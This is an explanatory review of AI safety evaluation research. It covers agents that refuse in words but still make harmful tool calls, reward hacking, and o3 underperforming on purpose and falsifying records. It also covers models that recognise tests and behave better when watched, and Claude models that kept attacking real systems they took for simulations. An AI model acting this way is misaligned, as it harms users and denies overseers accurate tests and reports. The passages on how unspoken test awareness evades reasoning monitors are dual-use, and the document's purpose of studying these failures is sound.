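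Training on whole conversations also helps. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) trained small models on simulated conversations in which the attacks adapted to the model's replies. On SafeMT, a benchmark developed separately, this training raised a combined safety score from 0.50 to 0.81 and lowered the rate of successful attacks at every conversation length. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced an update for risks that emerge gradually. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Without the starting rates, these figures don't show how many failures remain.

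### From chat to agents with tools

An agent can cause harm through its actions even if everything it writes is polite and cautious. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found no violations when models acted as chatbots, but violation rates of up to 85% when they had tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six frontier models and found that all of them sometimes refused a request in words but still attempted the forbidden action, even when the system prompt stressed safety.

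Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured this effect separately from how often a model refuses in general. They wrote matched versions of harmful requests for chat and for tools, and computed

divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat).

Divergence is the share of requests a model refuses in chat that lead to an unsafe action when it has tools. If a model refuses 80 requests in chat and 20 of those lead to an unsafe action with tools, its divergence is 25%. Among five open models, divergence ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every use was unsafe.

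A system prompt that stressed safety lowered Gemma 3 27B's divergence from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%. Gupta and colleagues also found that the activation pattern associated with refusal was weaker with tools in four of the five models. Restoring the pattern prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool. The weaker pattern therefore explains only part of the failure. The tool versions also named specific tools while the chat versions did not, so some of the divergence may come from this difference in wording.

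Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) changed less between the two conditions in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*. They gave 11 models the same harmful requests about images, with and without tools for examining the image. For some of these models, the table shows the percentage of harmful requests each failed to refuse, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Increase in points |
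|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 | 39.8 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1 | 31.4 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 18.1 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 | 25.5 | 4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6 | 41.0 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 16.8 | 2.3 |

Every model got worse on every benchmark, by 5.7 points on average. This drop is much smaller than the largest effects in the other studies, but the tests included recent commercial models and tools that are harmless in themselves. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image worsened results about as much as a real one, so the new visual information was not the main cause.

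Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool outputs cause failures by burying the original request. In support of this, repeating the request just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6% on average. They also found more failures after more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence because a model that is going to refuse is less likely to call tools.

#### Is safe behaviour harder to transfer than skill?

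Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that better training methods may not fully solve the problem, because safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than unconstrained behaviour does. For example, if a drone has to fly to a given point and nothing is in the way, moving the destination by a metre barely changes the best route. If there is a forbidden zone in between, the same change can switch the best route from one side of the zone to the other. Examples of safe routes to some destinations are therefore less useful for learning safe routes to others.

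They proved a related result for simple control systems, where safety means coping with the worst possible disturbances. A learner has to find the right controller K for each task. Lip(K) is the most that the controller can change per unit of change in the task. Under several technical conditions,

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_unsafe).

Here ‖A‖ measures how strongly the system's current state affects its next one, ‖B‖ measures how strongly the controller's actions affect that next state, and ‖R⁻¹‖ measures how lightly those actions are penalized. The number α, between 0 and 1, depends on how these effects align. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the coefficient is 1/(6‖A‖). With ‖A‖ = 0.1, the safe controller is at least 1.67 times as sensitive to the task as the unsafe one. With ‖A‖ = 0.25, the coefficient is 0.67, so the theorem doesn't show that the safe controller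 is more sensitive, though it was in every simulation.

Slutzky and colleagues then trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The table gives each agent's average error in imitating its teacher. The two agents' errors are on different scales.

| Agent | Teacher | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
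| Simulated drone | Avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Language model handling customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Language model handling customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The language model learned both teachers' behaviour about equally well on familiar tasks, but only the safe behaviour transferred poorly to unfamiliar ones. However, the model had just one billion parameters and learned only by imitation.

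*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports better transfer. Its agents could earn more by exceeding their permissions. Training on the task alone made them more skilled in new settings but also led to more violations. Safety training reduced violations on new tasks, when permissions were worded differently, and when each account had its own limit instead of the single overall limit used in training. The agents used broader permissions when given them, so they had not merely learned to do less. The new settings changed the names, documents and tools but kept the underlying rules, which may be why the behaviour transferred so well.

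### Goal misgeneralisation

A model that refuses harmful requests in chat but carries them out when it has tools may have learned to decline in words rather than to avoid causing harm. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in chat, so training there cannot distinguish them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this kind of ambiguity in CoinRun, a simple video game.

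The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In another test, they let the agent pass through the wall at the end. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. It had apparently learned to move right, which had earned the same reward in training as going to the coin.

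The score alone can hide this, because even an agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it by accident. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) found that the agent got the coin in 59% of the altered levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a baseline agent.

An agent that had lost its ability would get stuck or die. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by comparing how well two explanations fit the agent's path. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other is that it follows a fixed policy without one. If the reward is low but the goal explanation fits better, they call the failure goal misgeneralisation. They tested this in a small grid world, where one agent reliably headed for the wrong square and another had memorised its moves and got lost. The method gave a probability of over 99.9% that the first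 agent had a goal, and about 7% that the second did.

The difference matters for safety because an incompetent agent mostly causes accidents, while a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to do much more harm. Greater ability reduces accidents but can make a wrong goal more dangerous.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. In the 2023 repetition, another agent learned to go back for the coin after further training on the altered levels without any reward information. These results support the case for broader training, but the researchers already knew that the coin's position mattered. In a similar maze game, the agent kept relying on location until its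 goal had appeared across quite a large area.

### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Training can also make a model behave badly on particular inputs. Fine-tuning a chatbot on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it misbehave much more widely, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked in *Conditional misalignment* whether common remedies remove the problem or only hide it.

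Mixing good examples with the bad ones in the training data is one remedy for misalignment, but it can fail when the format of the prompt changes. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat. On standard questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when up to 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as code, the rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

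The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on good behaviour didn't fully solve the problem either. After 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the insecure code data. Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting, so that it is less likely to misbehave elsewhere. It worked on standard tests, but prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt brought the misbehaviour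 back, even when they meant the opposite. This effect was weaker when the model trained on its own outputs or the examples included reasoning.

Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are small and artificial, since they deliberately trained the models on bad examples. They also stress that the remedies still reduce misbehaviour overall. But they cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic that found a similar pattern in a model that had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly (reward hacking). After safety training on chat-like prompts, that model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

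All of this can happen without the model recognising that it is in a test. Bad examples in ordinary training data are likely to be mixed in with many good ones, so a developer could create a similar dependence on context by accident. How often this happens in commercial training is unknown.

### Do the failures shrink or move?

Failures have become less common on some kinds of input that developers have worked on, most clearly input translated into a less common language. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which tests how chatbots talk with children, also found that stronger models lost less quality over a conversation than weaker ones.

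Newer models are not always better, though. Takehi and colleagues found that tools did about the same harm in successive versions of Gemini and Claude, while the harm grew from 2.7 to 10.4 points between two versions of Kimi. Without any tools, Claude Opus 4.7 also failed to refuse more often than Opus 4.6. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in conversations of several turns. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the system prompt used on Anthropic's own website than without one, so a customer who builds a product on the model without a system prompt gets less protection.

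New abilities can also create situations that developers had no reason to cover in earlier safety training. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that could pursue one objective for a long time. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction in their environment, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it. Refusal training on single questions would not have revealed this problem, because it arose only after repeated attempts at a legitimate task.

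This fits Wei and colleagues' prediction that safety training has to expand with a model's abilities. But most of these studies test one kind of input on one generation of models. They can show that a particular gap has narrowed or a new one has opened, but not whether the total number of failures is falling.

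## Do test inputs resemble the inputs met in use?

Developers usually build a safety test around a failure they have in mind. They collect requests that are malicious, unusually difficult or known to have caused trouble, so the test contains far more of these than ordinary use does. This difference is a distribution shift, and OpenAI acknowledges that results from such tests may be less informative about how often a behaviour occurs across all real use.

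Test conditions can also differ from use on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that the company applies in production, so customers get a better protected system than the one in those tests. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.)

A language model can widen the gap between testing and use if it recognises that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, the work of more than a hundred experts, concluded that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds that some models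 can now tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

A short calculation shows what researchers need to measure. Suppose that a model takes a share a of test inputs for tests, and also takes a share b of real inputs for tests. It fails at a rate r₁ when it thinks it is in a test and at a rate r₂ when it thinks the situation is real. If the inputs are otherwise alike, then

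failure rate in use − failure rate in testing = (a − b) × (r₂ − r₁).

With a = 90%, b = 10%, r₁ = 0.1% and r₂ = 2%, the failure rate is 0.29% in testing and 1.81% in use. The gap disappears if the model can't tell tests from real use, or if it behaves the same way in both. Developers most often measure whether the model mentions being in a test, which isn't part of the formula.

### Can models tell?

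In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine frontier models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), who updated the method in *EvalDetectBench*, report that the best AUROC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. In the updated version, they gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, followed by questions such as whether the conversation had arisen from a genuine need. A transcript's score is the share of questions that the model answers with "evaluation".

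The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

The choice of transcripts and questions affects these figures. Needham and colleagues picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues found that using a fixed set of questions could lower another model's AUROC by up to 0.08. They also found that every model rated real conversations as more like real use when Claude had written the replies than when GPT or Gemini had. The model that wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores on real conversations. A test can therefore overstate or understate awareness if its real conversations come from a different mix of models than its test transcripts.

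Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

A badly behaved model may also be exposed if it fails to recognise some tests. *Deployment Awareness* argues that evaluation awareness is less dangerous than it seems, and considers a model that recognises most tests but not all. Suppose the model recognises 99% of tests and misbehaves 5% of the time when it treats a situation as real. In 10,000 tests, it would mistake about 100 for real use, and there is a more than 99% chance that it would misbehave in at least one of them. The measured failure rate would be only about 0.05%, but the developer would have seen the behaviour and could investigate.

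A more cautious model could avoid this by misbehaving only when it was confident that the situation was real. That requires recognising real use, which models seem to do poorly. When Li and colleagues showed six models real coding conversations and asked whether they were evaluations, the models said yes about half the time. The question may have prompted some of these answers, so models could make this mistake less often when nobody asks.

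### Do they say so?

Developers mostly measure awareness by having a second model search the first one's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. This gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified it as a test 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But unprompted remarks about being in a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a developer who counted only those would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four fifths.

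The higher figures also don't directly measure whether a model recognised the test while working on the task, because it may recognise the test only when the question makes it look back.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized". It also reported significantly more verbalized awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. That could mean that Sonnet 5 recognises more tests, or that it more often says so when it recognises one. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that this earlier card underestimates awareness and that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down.

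The best evidence on how models come to say they are being tested comes from an experimental version of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described this version in September 2025. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked it through a stage of reinforcement learning meant only to improve its capabilities. The share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. It never said this on capability tests, so it wasn't simply making the remark everywhere.

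The remarks also depended on incentives. In one scenario, when the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, awareness rose significantly during training by many definitions. It did not rise significantly when they said instead that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

### Does their behaviour change?

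Models that mention being in a test often behave more safely, but this doesn't show that recognising the test makes them safer. A model that reasons more carefully might both notice more tests and refuse more harmful requests. Researchers have therefore edited models' reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested. In the work by Apollo and OpenAI, these edits changed how often the model took covert actions. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study of open reasoning models in which such edits changed the answers little or not at all.

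In o3, more reasoning about oversight did not reliably lead to better behaviour. In one scenario, the model answers a survey in private and then gives a safety board what should be a copy of its answers. It reasoned more about oversight as capability training went on, but misaligned actions were about as common at the end as at the start. From capability training to the released model, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in a scenario that tempts the model to falsify records, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a scenario that tempts it to underperform, reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the improvement in the records scenario could mean that the model became more aligned or that it stopped putting its reasoning about oversight into words.

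#### Suppressing the representation of a test

Another experiment changes the model's activations directly. Researchers run the model on pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user", and take the average difference v between the activations. During a test, they replace the activations h with

h′ = h − c·v,

where c sets the strength of the change. If the model behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

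Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* already included such experiments in 2025. When Anthropic repeated them on Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts, with limited effects on other evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppression likewise increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with suppression, Mythos Preview was misaligned less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were without it. However, suppression reportedly increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in its predecessors.

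Anthropic gives two explanations for the result in Opus 4.6. In real use, the model may be more willing to help with misuse than the tests suggest. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would also protect it in real use. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thinks it should be fairly easy to find out which is right. One way would be to check whether the representation is also active when real users attempt misuse.

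Mowshowitz also notes that suppression reduced spoken awareness but sometimes had little effect on unspoken awareness. If the model still recognises the test, a small change in its behaviour is weak evidence that recognition doesn't matter.

#### Can anyone detect unspoken awareness?

To find out, Donnelly and colleagues needed a way to detect when a model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the section sign, §, to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. They then used further training to discourage the model from discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning. The table shows how often the sign appeared when the system prompt identified the model as one of this family, with and without a statement that the conversation was an evaluation.

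| Prompts | Sign appears (%) | Sign appears when told of an evaluation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0 | 94.3 |
| WildChat, conversations with real users | 14.8 | 62.1 |
| Agentic scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations that came before it. They used ten linear probes, 22 measures based on translating activations into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None consistently did better than chance.

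This is a reason not to rely on such tools to certify that a model is unaware of being evaluated. But the sign is an imperfect label for awareness. In the agentic scenarios it hardly ever appeared, even when the prompt said the conversation was an evaluation, so its absence there doesn't show that the model was unaware. The researchers also built their detectors on the original model, so some of the failure may come from the change of model.

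### Real systems mistaken for a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake, taking real systems for part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found six in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the OpenAI incident of the same month, by contrast, the models broke out of their test environment through a software flaw.

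The three Claude models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs, but continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

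Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents that were not a controlled comparison. The incidents do show that developers can be wrong about the conditions of their own tests, and that a model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do real harm. They also complicate the case for realistic tests, because cybersecurity tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target gives a model little reason to think it has left the test. Anthropic suggests that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the problem.

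### Tests built from real conversations

For a chatbot, the most direct way to make test inputs resemble real ones is to take them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with one ChatGPT model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the model's successor write the next reply. Automated graders checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and did the same for real traffic after the successor's release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

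In 13 cases, the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual collection of challenging prompts. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. In the replays, the new model showed about as much awareness of being tested as it later did in real traffic, and far less than in traditional tests.

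For GPT-5.4, however, the replays were about as accurate overall as simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, a way of exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any remaining difference from real traffic had to come from the simulated environment, for example from tools that didn't respond as they do in use. Removing that difference would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. Changes in users' questions therefore mattered less than flaws in the simulated environment,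 at least between two successive versions of the same product.

Williams and colleagues left out business customers, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from programmers who build products on the models, so the forecasts provide little evidence about these. They set out to detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour only if they occur in at least about 0.003% of replies.

Automated graders also introduce errors. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on a sample resembling real traffic and found that the model more often pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI suspected false positives explained the rise and planned to investigate. He argues that a developer should assume the worst until it has investigated.

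Outside researchers without access to private conversations can replay public ones. OpenAI tried this with five recent models and roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, and the forecasts were weaker than those from private conversations but still informative. People who agreed to share their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and chatbot use has changed since those chats took place.

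All replays also start from what users asked an earlier model. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, people may only start asking for it after release.

### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release can reveal these new uses while the number of users is still small. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, with layered safeguards, monitoring and continued testing. It intended the preview to show whether the safeguards prevented misuse and still let legitimate users work efficiently.

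The inputs are real, but the first users may not resemble later ones. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* reports that only customers approved by the White House had access to the model at first. Those customers probably included few teenagers in distress or amateur criminals.

Detecting rare failures this way also takes a lot of traffic, and any failure it finds has already happened to someone. If 3 million independent replies contain no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in a million for users like those in the preview. If the monitor catches only half of all failures, that limit doubles to 2 in a million.

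Monitoring can itself change how a model behaves. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model might behave well only where it believes someone is watching. It could then pass a closely monitored preview and misbehave for a customer whose data it expects nobody to record. There is little sign of this so far. In samples of real traffic, reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of internal coding conversations, and none of these cases showed that the model knew where it was deployed.

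### Forecasting the worst of many more inputs

Even a test with realistic inputs is tiny compared with real use, which is why Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest test queries. They convert each query's chance p of producing a harmful answer to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

For many kinds of data, the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If ψ(n) is the score that only 1 query in n exceeds, then

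ln(1/n) = A·ψ(n) + B.

The method fits the constants A and B to the ten highest scores and extends the line to larger n.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest 1 in 100 have at least a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1% chance. These minimum chances are 10⁻³ and 10⁻². For the riskiest 1 in n queries, the line implies that each tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 2/3.

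| Riskiest query in | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.89 | 13% |

A test that took one answer per query would probably find no failures, since even the riskiest query in the test fails only about 1 time in 100. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will probably fail about 1 time in 8.

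The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts depend heavily on the ten riskiest queries, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and the increase in real deployments can be much larger.

The method extrapolates only to more inputs of the same kind, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study distribution shifts. If the model would classify all 1,000 queries as tests, the forecast describes the worst of 100,000 queries that it would also classify as tests. The researchers suggest updating the forecast with live traffic, which would make it less vulnerable to a shift but could begin only after release.

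#### Estimating very small probabilities

Wu and Hilton studied a related problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Given a distribution D of inputs, a model M and a test C that equals 1 when an output is harmful, they want to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

If the probability of failure on an input is far below 1/n, a sample of n inputs will almost always contain no failures. Sampling then can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton studied a simplified case in which the harmful output is a single chosen token.

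Importance sampling, which Jones and colleagues suggest for their method, can help when a developer knows what makes a failure more likely. Suppose a model fails on 20% of prompts that contain a certain word and on no others, and that one prompt in a million contains it. If the developer draws 1,000 prompts, half of them containing the word, about 100 will produce failures. Each failure gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002, because the developer has made the word 500,000 times as common. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.000002/1,000, or 2 in 10 million. A developer who doesn't know about the word can't choose prompts this way.

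*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by splitting a rare event into less rare steps. Suppose a score measures how close an input comes to producing the chosen token. The developer finds the score that 1 input in 10 reaches, generates more inputs that reach it, and then finds the higher score that 1 in 10 of those reach. After eight steps, the probability that an input reaches the final score is 0.1⁸, or 10⁻⁸. With 1,000 inputs per step, this takes 8,000 inputs, while ordinary sampling would need about 100 million to see a single case on average. The paper also proposes a new way to grade such estimates, because underestimates can hide a real danger and overestimates can waste auditors' time.

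These methods also need a precise description of the input distribution and, like the forecasts, their answers hold only for that distribution.
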